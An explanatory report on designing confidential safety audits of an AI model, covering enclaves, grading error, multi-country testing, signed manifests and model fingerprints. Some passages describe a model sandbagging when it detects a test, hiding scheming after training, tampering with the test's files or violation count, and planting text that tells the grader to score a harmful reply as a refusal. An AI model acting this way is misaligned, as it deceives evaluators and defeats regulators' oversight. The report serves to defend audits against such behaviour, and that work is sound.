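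OpenMined used differential privacy as a further safeguard in audits of recommendation systems at DailyMotion and LinkedIn, described in *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*. Differential privacy adds a controlled amount of random noise to a result so that one person's record has very little effect on it. It suits audits that use real people's data. M's prompts involve invented people and the enclave releases only one total, so noise would make the score less accurate without protecting anyone.

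### Who grades the answers

AILuminate normally grades answers with software. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes an official test with 12,000 private prompts per language, graded by a tuned group of models. In the 2026 pilot, AVERI's staff graded the answers instead. People can recognise a strange answer that a model would misjudge, but they have to see the answers, so M's test will use an open model inside the enclave to grade them.

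The grader has to judge what the answers contain as well as detect refusals. M refused 580 of the 600 prompts and answered 20. Suppose 8 answers contained only harmless general advice and 12 gave real help with something dangerous. If the parties have agreed to count only dangerous help as a violation, M's violation rate is 12 out of 600, or 2%.

That 2% is an estimate, because another 600 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different count. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty and works well for rare events. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of prompts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

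(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.02 and n = 600, this comes to about 0.0231 ± 0.0116, an interval of 1.1% to 3.5%. If M had no violations in the 600 answers, the interval would run from zero to about 0.6%. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would then give zero for both ends, even though 600 good answers can't prove that M never misbehaves.

The interval assumes that the grader makes no mistakes. If it missed one violation in ten and wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a hundred, it would on average find 10.8 of the 12 real violations and add 5.9 false ones from the other 588 answers. The total would be about 17 violations, or 2.8% of answers, and more than a third of them would be false. When violations are rare, a low rate of wrongly flagging harmless answers can distort the count more than a higher rate of missing harmful ones.

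The institute should therefore measure both kinds of error on answers that people have already graded, including difficult ones such as a reply that opens with a refusal but then gives the instructions. It could also negotiate an exception to the terms that lets one of its own staff read the flagged answers on a guarded screen and correct the count. The developer's staff could not take part, because they could guess the prompts from the answers.

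### Problems that secrecy does not solve

A hidden test can still be a poor measure of safety. MLCommons warns that doing well on AILuminate does not mean a model is safe, and that results vary considerably because of the choice of prompts and errors in automatic grading. Experts write the prompts to be clear-cut, rather than taking them from real users. If the institute's 600 prompts all ask for dangerous help in plain words, M's score is weak evidence of how M would respond to a user who hides the same request inside a story or spreads it over ten messages.

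Secrecy also makes a weak test harder to notice, since outside researchers can't criticise prompts they haven't seen. MLCommons partly addresses this by publishing 12,000 practice prompts per language. The institute could publish 50 example prompts that it doesn't use in the test, and ask an independent expert to review the actual test prompts under a confidentiality agreement.

The enclave hides the prompts from the developer, but M has to read them. A model may be able to detect from a prompt's style that it is being tested, and behave more cautiously than it would with a customer. Google's safety report for a recent model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The institute can make its prompts look more like ordinary messages by adding typing errors and irrelevant details. With the developer's agreement, it can also check M's internal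 activations for signs that M has detected the test.

Some problems may no longer be visible in the finished model. According to MINT Research, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that a model may begin to scheme partway through training and then hide it, or stop showing it, before release. Apollo studied checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of an OpenAI o3 model that had not had safety training. In one scenario, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against its developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. An enclave could hold checkpoints of M as easily as the final version, but the developer would have to agree to provide them.

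Long agent tasks are a poor fit for an enclave, because M can't have open internet access there. Suppose the institute wants to know whether M can break into a company's network, a task for which M would normally use a search engine. The institute could copy a few thousand web pages into the enclave instead, but M might then fail because the page it needed was missing. Each tool inside the enclave also gives both sides more software to review.

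### Whether attestation would stop a model that tampered with its test

An agent that can run programs might also try to change the test itself. Trask and colleagues suggest that the machine would then halt by itself, but attestation covers only start-up, so it would not detect changes made during the test. How much that matters depends on what M changes.

If M edited the test program's file on disk, the copy already running would continue unchanged, and the signed hash from start-up would stay the same.

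M might then restart the test program to run the edited version. Some systems have a virtual security chip that can record more of the software as it loads. If this record included the edited program, the next report would contain a different hash. But the machine would stop only if somebody had asked for a new report, compared it with the expected one and set up a way to shut the enclave down.

M might also leave every program unchanged but edit the file that holds the running count, changing 12 violations to 2. All the hashes would still match, because ordinary attestation covers software, not a number that is supposed to change during the test.

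The suggestion is therefore wrong for enclaves as they work today, although engineers could build something closer to what it describes. A monitoring program outside M's reach could request a new report every minute and stop the test if anything had changed. Better still, engineers could prevent changes by making the test program read-only and running M's tools in a separate sandbox that can't reach the count. The locked manifest in 2cVM would help, because M could not give itself a new permission during the test.

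None of these measures would stop M from misleading the grader through the text of its replies. M could give dangerous instructions and then add a sentence telling the grader to count the reply as a refusal. That sentence would pass through a permitted channel and change no software. M could do this even in the institute's simple question-and-answer test, where it has no tools, so the institute should include a few such replies when it tries out the grader.

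## Running the same evaluation in several countries

M's 12 violations in 600 answers come from a test in English. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Malay or Korean. Suppose institutes in two more countries, D and E, therefore want to repeat the test in their own languages.

Federated evaluation is one way to run a test in several places. The test code goes to each site, sometimes with an encrypted copy of the model. Each site runs the code on data it does not share and sends back only the scores.

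Federated learning also sends code to the data, but it does so to train a model. Each site trains a copy on its own data and returns the changes to the weights, and a central server merges these into a new copy for the next round. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, point out that scores carry far less information than weight changes do. A site can also disconnect from the network while an evaluation runs, which makes it easier to check what leaves afterwards. But a score can still reveal information about an individual, for example when a hospital has only one patient with a rare tumour and reports the model's score on that tumour.

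### How hospitals test models on their own scans

MedPerf is an open platform from MLCommons for testing medical AI. It sends the models to hospitals so that hospitals don't have to share patient records. They hesitate to share them because a leak could bring lawsuits and bad publicity, privacy law restricts what they may send, and the AI developer may get most of the benefit. A data-sharing agreement alone often takes several months.

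Four groups take part. A benchmark committee, which may include regulators, doctors and patients' representatives, designs the test. Data owners, such as hospitals, hold the scans. Model owners supply the models, and a platform provider runs the server that coordinates the work. The process goes as follows:

1. The committee defines the medical task, the eligible patients, the way experts label the scans and the scoring. It registers three containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. One prepares data, one runs an example model and one computes scores. The platform's administrator then approves the benchmark.
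2. Model owners package their models in the same way. After a trial run shows that a model works with the benchmark, the committee decides whether to admit it.
3. Each hospital runs the preparation container, which converts its scans to a common format and looks for corrupted files. The hospital registers a description of the dataset on the server, but the scans stay where they are.
4. The hospital downloads the models, runs them on its scans and computes the scores.
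5. Someone at the hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to upload them. The platform combines the uploaded scores and shares them under the committee's rules.

A hospital's right to approve the upload protects patients, but the hospital could also use it to withhold an embarrassing score. The committee should therefore record which sites ran the test and which reported a result.

MedPerf's main early use was a 2022 competition for models that outline brain tumours on scans, which ran 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. Participants complained about thin documentation and sparse error logs, and administrators had to check by hand whether a dataset suited a model. By August 2024, 51 institutions had joined a follow-up study, according to MLCommons. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) reports that hospitals still do not describe their registered data in a common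 way, so each benchmark needs its own code to convert the data.

The original design did little to protect the models. Each hospital received a working copy, and Karargyris and colleagues left any protection to the models' owners. In August 2026, Google and MLCommons launched a version that runs in enclaves on Google's cloud. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that it uses H100 GPUs and Intel's TDX, the same combination as the double-blind pilot, and that brain-tumour researchers already use it. Trask and colleagues describe the models in this work as encrypted medical imaging models.

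Running the test on Google's machines requires the scans to leave the hospital, although in encrypted form. If the data centre is abroad, the hospital also has to comply with the rules on transferring personal data. In an earlier proof of concept, MLCommons put the dataset in an enclave that could be located at the hospital. This keeps the scans on site, but it also gives the hospital's staff physical access to the machine running someone else's model, and attacks such as TEE.fail require that access.

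Mitchell reports that one model in the brain-tumour work was 95% accurate at one institution and only 63% accurate at another. The average, 79%, would not describe its accuracy at either institution. Differences in the patients, the scanners or the doctors' labelling might explain the gap, but the scores alone are not enough to identify the cause.

M needs the opposite arrangement from a hospital model because its weights cannot easily leave A, whereas 600 prompts fit in a small file. The institutes in B, D and E should each rent an enclave in A and send their encrypted prompts there, much as AVERI and Singapore's institute did in the 2026 pilot.

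### Sending questions to a company's data

Outside researchers can use the same approach to study a company's records. The Christchurch Call is a coalition of more than 120 governments, companies and civil-society groups that formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in Christchurch, New Zealand. In 2023 it ran a pilot with OpenMined and the French video platform Dailymotion, and similar ones with Twitter and LinkedIn.

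The researchers wanted to know whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion put data about its videos on a secure server, including how strongly the algorithm recommended each one, and gave the researchers mock data to use while writing their code. It reviewed their question and code, then let the code run on the real data. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because they never saw the underlying data, both sides avoided an extensive legal review.

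This result holds only if Dailymotion uploaded complete and accurate data. Beers and Toner also point out that in OpenMined's deployments so far, the company could reject any question. They suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research they would rather refuse. Without such a law, a regulator that sent the same question to platforms in several countries might get answers only from those with no damaging results to hide.

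### What the international network tested

National institutes have also tested language models together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom is coordinating it in 2026, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute.

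*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of safeguards in ten languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of agents. The network published the agent results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), so the models are now old, and the lessons about method remain more useful than the scores.

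| Test | Who ran it | Models | Material | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open | Up to 699 prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu | Acceptable answers: 85.1% for one model, 73.7% for the other |
| Agents: data leaks and fraud | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | One closed, one open | 156 tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu | Tasks handled safely: about 46% and 23% |
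| Agents: hacking | Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia | Two open | 119 puzzles from two public benchmarks | Puzzles solved: about 68% and 57% on the easier benchmark, 11% and 8% on the harder |

In the safeguards test, the models did slightly worse overall in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English results. They were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. At least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. However, both models handled requests for private information better in some other languages than in English. In the test of leaks and fraud, models did slightly better in English on average, but this advantage disappeared for some models and types of task.

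Singapore ran most of the first two tests, using its open-source toolkit Moonshot. The other members helped with translation and graded answers in their own languages. In the hacking test, three institutes each ran the models from a shared baseline and then changed different settings. Five of the six models had open weights and most of the tasks were public, so the institutes had little to hide from a developer. Their work is good evidence about how to compare results across countries, but it did not test whether they could do so with secret prompts and weights.

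### What has to match

These exercises uncovered many ways to get a different score from the same model. Before B, D and E compare their results for M, they need to agree on the following:

1. Prompts and translations. A literal translation can change what a prompt asks. Canada's team translated prompts into Cantonese for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs facing Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some of the prompts invalid. The institutes should agree on the country as well as the language, and a native speaker should check that each prompt still asks for the same dangerous thing. They should also translate offline, because an online translation service would receive all 600 secret prompts as readable text.
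2. Settings. Matching temperatures may not be enough. On the easier hacking benchmark, one model's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The other model was much less sensitive, probably because additional settings limited which tokens it could pick. In the test of leaks and fraud, South Korea found no significant effect of temperature between 0 and 1. The three institutes should copy every sampling setting, along with M's system prompt and the limit on answer length.
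3. Agent software. If the institutes later test M as an agent, they will need identical tools and files. One hacking puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this error caused four failures in ten attempts. In another puzzle, both models failed all ten times. The test machine could not download a file that opened normally in a browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. Some of these puzzles were still solvable, but the scores probably understated what the models could do.
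4. Number of attempts. About half of the easier hacking puzzles had mixed results, with a model solving the same puzzle on some attempts and failing on others. If M gives a dangerous answer to a prompt 10% of the time, it has a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. A site that counted any violation in five attempts would therefore find many more than a site that tried once. In the hacking test, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five is a reasonable number if the institutes can afford it.
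5. Grading model. In the safeguards test, the automatic grader disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In the test of leaks and fraud, graders were usually too lenient but were stricter than people in Mandarin. Using one grader everywhere therefore does not guarantee one standard, and each institute has to check the grader in its own language.
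6. Refusals and failures. The test of leaks and fraud counted it as a failure if an agent refused a harmless task. In some tasks it also counted an agent's inability to use its tools, so a low score could mean incompetence as well as danger. Annotators could mark a technical breakdown as "not applicable", but the formula still divided the passes by all tasks, so breakdowns lowered the score. For M, the institutes should decide beforehand how to count gibberish, an empty answer, or a reply in the wrong language.

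The network's members agree that evaluators should report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and should include estimates of uncertainty. They have not settled how much to share when details might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. UK AISI also lists how flexible report templates should be as an open question. For M, a fixed template would make differences between the sites easier to spot, and it would not have to reveal any prompts.

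### Three sites and a misleading average

Suppose the institutes run their tests and get these results:

| Site | Violations | Other answers | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 588 | 2.0% |
| D | 15 | 585 | 2.5% |
| E | 33 | 567 | 5.5% |
| All three | 60 | 1,740 | 3.3% |

It would be easy to report that M has a violation rate of 3.3%. Before doing so, the institutes should check whether the sites differ by more than chance would explain. If M had the same rate everywhere, each site would expect 20 violations and 580 other answers. A chi-squared test measures how far the real counts are from these. For each count, it takes

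(observed − expected)² ÷ expected

and adds up the results. The violations contribute 3.2 for B, 1.25 for D and 8.45 for E. The other answers add about 0.44 in total, which brings the sum to about 13.3.

Three sites give two degrees of freedom, because the overall total and any two of the counts determine the third. The p-value is therefore e<sup>−13.3/2</sup>, or about 0.001, so chance alone would rarely produce differences this large.

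The pooled rate is therefore misleading. Its 95% confidence interval, 2.6% to 4.3%, contains none of the three sites' rates. The rates at B and D are compatible, since a gap that large would arise by chance more than half the time.

The test needs large samples. If each site ran only 60 prompts and its rate stayed roughly the same, the p-value would be about 0.5, and the institutes might wrongly conclude that the sites agreed. Seah and colleagues had a similar problem with 156 tasks per language, where a gap of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

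The chi-squared test also treats the three sets of answers as unrelated, although they come from translations of the same 600 prompts. The institutes can learn more by comparing results prompt by prompt. Suppose 10 prompts produced violations in both B and E, 2 only in B and 23 only in E. To find out why E had more violations, the institutes would start with those 23 prompts. This comparison requires a result for each prompt, which the enclaves should release only to the institutes.

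### Finding the cause

The institutes should agree on their checks before they see any counts. Otherwise they may investigate E because its count is bad and never check whether D's count is too good.

The easiest check is to compare the signed records from the three enclaves. If E's enclave loaded a quantised copy of M or left out its system prompt, the difference should appear in the records, provided they cover the weights and the system prompt.

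The grader should be checked next. If M gave only 12 dangerous answers in E's language, a grader that caught all 12 and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the other 588 would report 33. That error rate is modest compared with the disagreements in the safeguards test. People who read the language should regrade the 33 flagged answers and a random sample of the rest, on a guarded screen if the answers cannot leave the enclave. D should do the same with its own answers, because a lenient grader could have missed violations there.

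If the count is correct, E's institute should run B's English prompts in its own enclave, with B's grader. A result near 33 would suggest that something in E's set-up caused the difference, such as a setting missing from the records. A result near 12 would suggest that the difference depends on the language.

In that case, either the translation made the prompts more likely to succeed or M is less careful in E's language. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the differences in grades between English answers and their counterparts in other languages came from real differences in content rather than the graders' subjectivity. But this finding does not show which explanation is correct, because a poorly translated prompt can also change the content of an answer.

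To test whether the model or the translation caused the extra violations, a second translator who has not seen the first version could translate all 600 prompts again. Retranslating only the 33 that produced violations would bias the result, because some of those failed by chance and would probably pass a second time whatever the wording. If the new translation also produces about 33 violations, M is probably weaker in that language. If the count falls to about 12, the first translation is more likely the cause.

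If M proves weaker in E's language, the institutes should report the three rates separately. The regulator in C can then use the rates for the languages people there speak. If 80% of dangerous requests in C were in E's language and 20% in English, the expected violation rate would be about 4.8%, more than twice the rate B found in English.

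## Recording exactly which system was tested

The institutes in B, D and E have measured violation rates between 2.0% and 5.5%, but each rate applies only to the system that ran in their enclaves. To compare that system with the one on sale, the regulator in C needs a record precise enough to show any change without revealing M's weights.

### Reducing a model to one hash

Suppose M's weights fill 200 files and take up 1,000 gigabytes in total. The developer could hand over 200 separate hashes, but a structure called a Merkle tree combines them into one. With four files, it works as follows:

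1. Hash each file to get h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. Hash these in pairs: p = H(h1, h2) and q = H(h3, h4).
3. Hash the two results together: R = H(p, q). R is the root.

Changing one bit of the third file changes h3, q and R. The developer can also prove that the third file belongs to the model without showing the others. It supplies that file with h4 and p, and anyone can then compute h3, q and R in turn. With 200 files, the developer would supply at most eight hashes, because eight rounds of pairing cover up to 256 files. *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking how a model was trained, uses the same method for pieces of large tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up a model's weights.

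Ordinary model signing often uses a plain list. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry group's guide, recommends signing one manifest that lists every file with its hash. The signer can hash the files in parallel and split extremely large ones into portions. The manifest needs a standard format because even an extra space would change its hash. The guide also suggests adding a root hash, a short string that other documents can use to refer to the whole model.

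### Committing to a version before the test

A commitment fixes a value now and lets its owner reveal it later. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment as hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the value, and binding, meaning the owner cannot later pass off a different value as the original.

The developer can commit to M by choosing a random number r and publishing K = H(R, r). To open the commitment, the developer reveals R and r, and anyone can check that they produce K. The weights stay secret throughout, and the enclave can check R against the weights it receives.

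*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses a similar formula and explains that the random number is what keeps the hashed values hidden. A plain hash would hide a trillion secret weights, because nobody could guess them, but it would not hide the temperature. If the developer published only the hash of "temperature 0.7", an outsider could hash every plausible temperature and find the match within a second.

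The developer should publish K before the test begins. Luck and colleagues show that a developer who sees the test data before committing can prepare a model that passes the test but behaves badly on other data, even if cryptography later proves that the same model is in use. The enclave should already keep the developer from seeing the prompts, but an early commitment also prevents the developer from switching versions after an interrupted run. Because commitments hide their contents, the developer could publish 50 of them and open only the one for the model that scored highest. The institute should therefore accept only one commitment for each audit and count any others as earlier attempts.

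### How developers sign models today

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another industry group, offers a free tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature is stored in a separate file, so signing a model does not alter it. One signature can cover the weights, the configuration files and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens.

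Whoever steals a long-lived signing key can sign altered models until somebody notices. Sigstore, an open project that provides signing services, reduces this risk with certificates that expire quickly. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process:

1. The signer proves its identity through a login service.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.
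3. The signature and the certificate go into a transparency log.
4. The signer stores a proof of inclusion with the model, which shows that the log contains the entry.

Anyone can check the signature years later, even though the certificate has expired. The log can also expose a rogue employee who signs a model in the company's name, if someone monitors it. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to check the log for entries they did not make.

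The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, since an insider could tamper with the model in between. Users should check the signature just before loading the model into memory. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Customers can download these models and check them for themselves, which they can't do with M.

The coalition's guide distinguishes claims about a model's files, claims about how the model was made, and claims about its properties, such as a test score. In each case, the reader has to decide whether to trust the signer. For M, the developer should sign the root and the institute should sign the test result, so that each vouches only for what it did itself.

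### Why the weights are not enough

Suppose a filter, rather than M itself, produced 30 of the 580 refusals. If the provider in C switches the filter off, violations could rise from 12 to as many as 42, or 7% of the prompts, but the hash of the weights would stay the same.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CertClaim* that changing a model's settings can affect the behaviour of a coding agent more than altering the model's weights. They ran Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, in nine configurations that an honest provider might use, and measured how far the agent's behaviour moved from the default. For three of these configurations, the median distance was between 4.6 and 13.5 on a standardised scale. For three models with altered weights, it was between 1.7 and 3.1.

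Those distances come from coding tasks, which rarely call for a refusal. One of the altered models in the study no longer tended to refuse, and it would probably stand out much more on the institute's 600 prompts. The record therefore has to cover both the weights and the settings, since either may matter more in a particular test.

A system manifest is a signed list of everything that made up the tested system. This one is for M, with invented values and shortened hashes:

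| Part | Value in the test | How a change could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 200 files, root 9c41; tensor root e07b | Retraining could remove refusals |
| Tokeniser and message format | 5a13 | M could misread where the user's message begins |
| Numerical precision | 8 bits | Rounding could tip a close choice between two tokens |
| System prompt | Commitment 2f96 | An instruction to be cautious could produce more refusals |
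| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, at most 500 tokens | Improbable answers could become more common |
| Reasoning mode | Off | Working through a request first could change M's decision |
| Safety filters | Output filter version 2, b8d4 | Without it, users would see answers that it now blocks |
| Routing | Every request goes to M | A smaller model could answer requests that look easy |
| Tools and document retrieval | None | A search could supply dangerous details that M lacks |
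| Serving software | Version 6.1, 41ac; 300 hidden lines, 7e55 | Hidden code could replace M's answers |
| Hardware | 16 H100 GPUs | The arithmetic could run in a different order |

With a top-p of 0.95, the software picks only from the most probable tokens, which together have 95% of the probability. The hardware and serving software matter partly because computers round their results. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Differences this small rarely matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one is picked, and so the rest of the answer.

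The test program should fill in as many rows as it can from the files and settings it actually loads. If the developer typed in "Reasoning mode: off", the developer's signature would show only that the developer had made that statement. Some rows describe the service around M, such as the routing, and the enclave can confirm those only for the test itself.

The developer may want to keep the system prompt secret, so the manifest contains a commitment to it. If the developer gives every row its own random number and combines the rows in a Merkle tree, it can later reveal the system prompt to the regulator alone. The regulator can then check that the text belongs to the signed manifest without seeing the other hidden rows.

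The institute then signs a separate statement that links the manifest's hash to the prompts' hash, the grader, the number of attempts and the 12 violations. *Attestable Audits* similarly links the hashes of the model, test code and dataset to the result, and publishes the record in a transparency log. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) designed a similar signed record for AI systems that score grant applications. He stresses that the record shows which system processed an application, not whether the score was fair.

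### When the hash changes but the model does not

File hashes can also raise false alarms. If an engineer in C combines M's 200 files into 100 larger ones, all the file hashes change even though the weights stay the same. The same happens when a website converts a model to another file format or someone puts the files in a compressed archive.

*TAO* (2025), a method for checking a model's calculations, avoids most of this by hashing each tensor separately. It sorts the tensors by name and hashes each one's raw numbers along with their type, shape and layout, so it doesn't matter how the tensors are divided into files. If the weights are in a compressed archive, the checker unpacks it first.

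Bicakci records one hash of the original document and another of a standardised version. The manifest for M likewise has two roots, a file root and a tensor root. If the file root has changed but the tensor root matches, the weights have probably only been repackaged. The regulator would still need to check the tokeniser and configuration files, which the tensor root does not cover.

A tensor hash can still change when M's behaviour does not, for example when an engineer renames a tensor. Reordering the units inside a layer and making the matching change to the next layer also changes the hash but not the model's answers. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* rounds the weights to eight decimal places before hashing, which prevents some hash changes caused by differences in how computers write numbers. But two almost identical weights can still round to different values, and rounding can hide a deliberate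 change that is small enough.

Neither root helps with quantisation, so the parties have to decide whether they will accept the quantised model.

### Agreeing which versions still count

Lu and colleagues argue that a claim to run a certain model should also state which configurations are permitted. Their "deployment contract" names the model and a limited set of configurations. Each configuration fixes everything the provider controls: the sampling settings, the reasoning mode, the provider's own prompts and the precision of the weights. The contracts in their experiments had six to nine configurations, and an honest provider had to use one of them throughout a check. A test based on the contract wrongly accused honest Qwen services in 1.4% of cases, compared with 68.6% for a test that used the same evidence but treated only the default configuration as honest.

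They accepted the official 8-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B but treated the official 4-bit version as a substitute, even though both came from the model's developer. Which versions to accept is a choice, and for M the parties should make it before they see any results. Otherwise, a provider caught using a cheaper version could argue that the version was equivalent.

Each authorised configuration should be a complete manifest. If the parties instead listed two system prompts, two temperatures and two filters separately as acceptable, the provider could combine them in eight ways. Testing a few of these combinations would not show that the others were safe, since a filter that works well with one system prompt might miss answers produced under another.

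The evidence required should depend on what has changed. If only the file packaging is different, matching tensor hashes and unchanged settings should be enough. If the serving software is new, the institute could first compare the probabilities M assigns to the next token on a set of public prompts, then rerun the 600 secret prompts if the differences are more than trivial. The institute should always rerun the secret prompts after a new system prompt, filter or round of training.

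Quantisation calls for evidence of where the smaller model came from and of how it behaves. An enclave can provide the first by signing a record that it converted one set of weights into another, but this record does not show how the smaller model behaves. *Attestable Audits* goes too far in suggesting that such a record can convince others that an audit of the quantised model is a valid approximation for the original. In its own experiments, a 4-bit version of a Llama model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the 16-bit version, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could handle. On a test of toxic replies, the rates were almost equal, at 2.4% and 2.6%. The smaller model might therefore be an acceptable substitute on the toxicity test but a poor one on the general knowledge test.

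A rerun that finds no significant difference does not prove equivalence. The parties should instead agree on the largest increase in the violation rate they would tolerate, then check whether the results rule out a larger one. Suppose they choose one percentage point. On 600 prompts, the tested version of M produces 12 violations and a 4-bit version produces 15, an increase of 0.5 points. If 10 prompts produce violations in both versions, 2 only in the original and 5 only in the 4-bit version, a prompt-by-prompt comparison gives an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 1.4 points. The results therefore do not rule out an increase above the one-point limit.

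The 4-bit version fails the agreed check because an increase of more than one point remains plausible. With 2,400 prompts and the same proportions, the largest plausible increase would be about 0.9 points, and the version would pass. Writing 1,800 more secret prompts is expensive, but raising the limit to 1.5 points would let M's violation rate almost double.

### Fingerprints that show where a model came from

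Researchers have also developed fingerprints meant to survive changes to the weights. They were mostly addressing a different problem, in which someone copies a model, modifies it and presents it as their own. *AWM*, for example, compares weight matrices to find out whether a developer trained a model from scratch or started from an existing one. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions that fingerprinting helped reveal that a group of Stanford students had plagiarised MiniCPM, an open model.

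Some methods look directly at the weights, while others feed the model a set of inputs and study its activations. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, use the second approach in their method, TrFP. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which changes a long list of internal numbers. TrFP measures how far each layer moves the list relative to its size:

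‖new list − old list‖ ÷ ‖old list‖

The double bars stand for the length of the list, treated as a vector. TrFP also records how this ratio changes from one layer to the next and how far the list has moved since the start. It repeats this for 200 inputs and compares the resulting pattern with another model's. A score of at least 0.5 counts as evidence of common descent.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on 56 models from seven families. It correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated ones. REEF, an earlier method that compares activations more directly, also identified every related pair, but at the same threshold it misclassified every unrelated pair as related. One reason is a statistical bias that can make even random data look similar. After correcting for this bias, Tang and colleagues still found substantial similarity between unrelated models, probably because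 developers train them on similar text.

REEF looks better on LeaFBench, the benchmark in *SoK*, which covers 149 versions of seven models that developers had altered or deployed in 13 ways. Shao and colleagues report AUC, the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one. Guessing would get 0.5. REEF got 0.896, while HuRef and PDF, which use the weights, got 0.994 and 0.995. These results are compatible with Tang's because AUC depends only on how a method ranks pairs. In a real dispute, somebody also has to choose a threshold score for calling two models related.

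HuRef and PDF scored 1.000 on quantised models and about 0.98 on fine-tuned ones. Much heavier training can make such methods fail. When Tang and colleagues compared Llama 2 with a version trained on another 700 billion tokens, ICS, a measure from the HuRef work, fell to 0.016, too low to reveal the connection. TrFP still gave 0.9995.

### Marks planted by the owner

An owner can also train a model to give an unusual reply to a secret trigger. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* as a way for owners to recognise a model they have shared when they can reach it only through an API. Shao and colleagues call these marks watermarks because adding one changes the model.

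How well the marks survive changes to the model depends on their design. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that its marks remained almost perfect after quantisation to eight and four bits. Those in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) survived quantisation and, in most models, further training. Many marks are less likely to survive merging, which combines the weights of two models. *CTCC* (2025) found that a mark called HashChain stopped working even when the marked model made up 80% of the mixture. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that its mark worked nearly 100% of the time after merging, while two older designs quickly failed. Each paper promotes its own method, so the comparisons with rivals deserve some caution.

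The developer would have to plant the mark in M before the test, since planting it afterwards would produce a different model from the one the institute tested.

### Why surviving fine-tuning is a fault in an audit

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that many such fingerprints have been tested mainly on whether they survive fine-tuning. LeaFBench counts a match with a fine-tuned copy as a correct answer. This makes sense for an owner, because a thief could otherwise hide a stolen model with a little extra training. But if the provider in C fine-tunes M to refuse less, the institute's result no longer applies, and the regulator needs the check to fail.

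| Fingerprint | Built to prove | After repackaging | After quantisation | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Two copies are identical | File hash changes; tensor hash usually matches | Changes | Changes |
| Weights or activations | One model descends from another | Survives | Usually survives | Usually survives |
| Planted mark | The model contains the owner's mark | Survives | Survives in the best designs | Depends on the design |

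Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. When Tang and colleagues rearranged the weights of two models without changing what the models computed, TrFP gave scores of about 0.997, slightly below 1 because of rounding. The Llama 2 version with 700 billion tokens of extra training scored higher, at 0.9995. These were different base models, but a threshold high enough to detect that training would also have rejected the harmless rearrangements.

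If an exact hash fails to match, the regulator could still use a descent fingerprint. If the provider let the regulator inspect the weights, a high score would suggest that the service ran an altered version of M, and a low score would suggest an unrelated model. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a commitment that would both confirm that two sets of weights are identical and link later versions of a model to earlier ones.

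## Checking the deployed model with the provider's help

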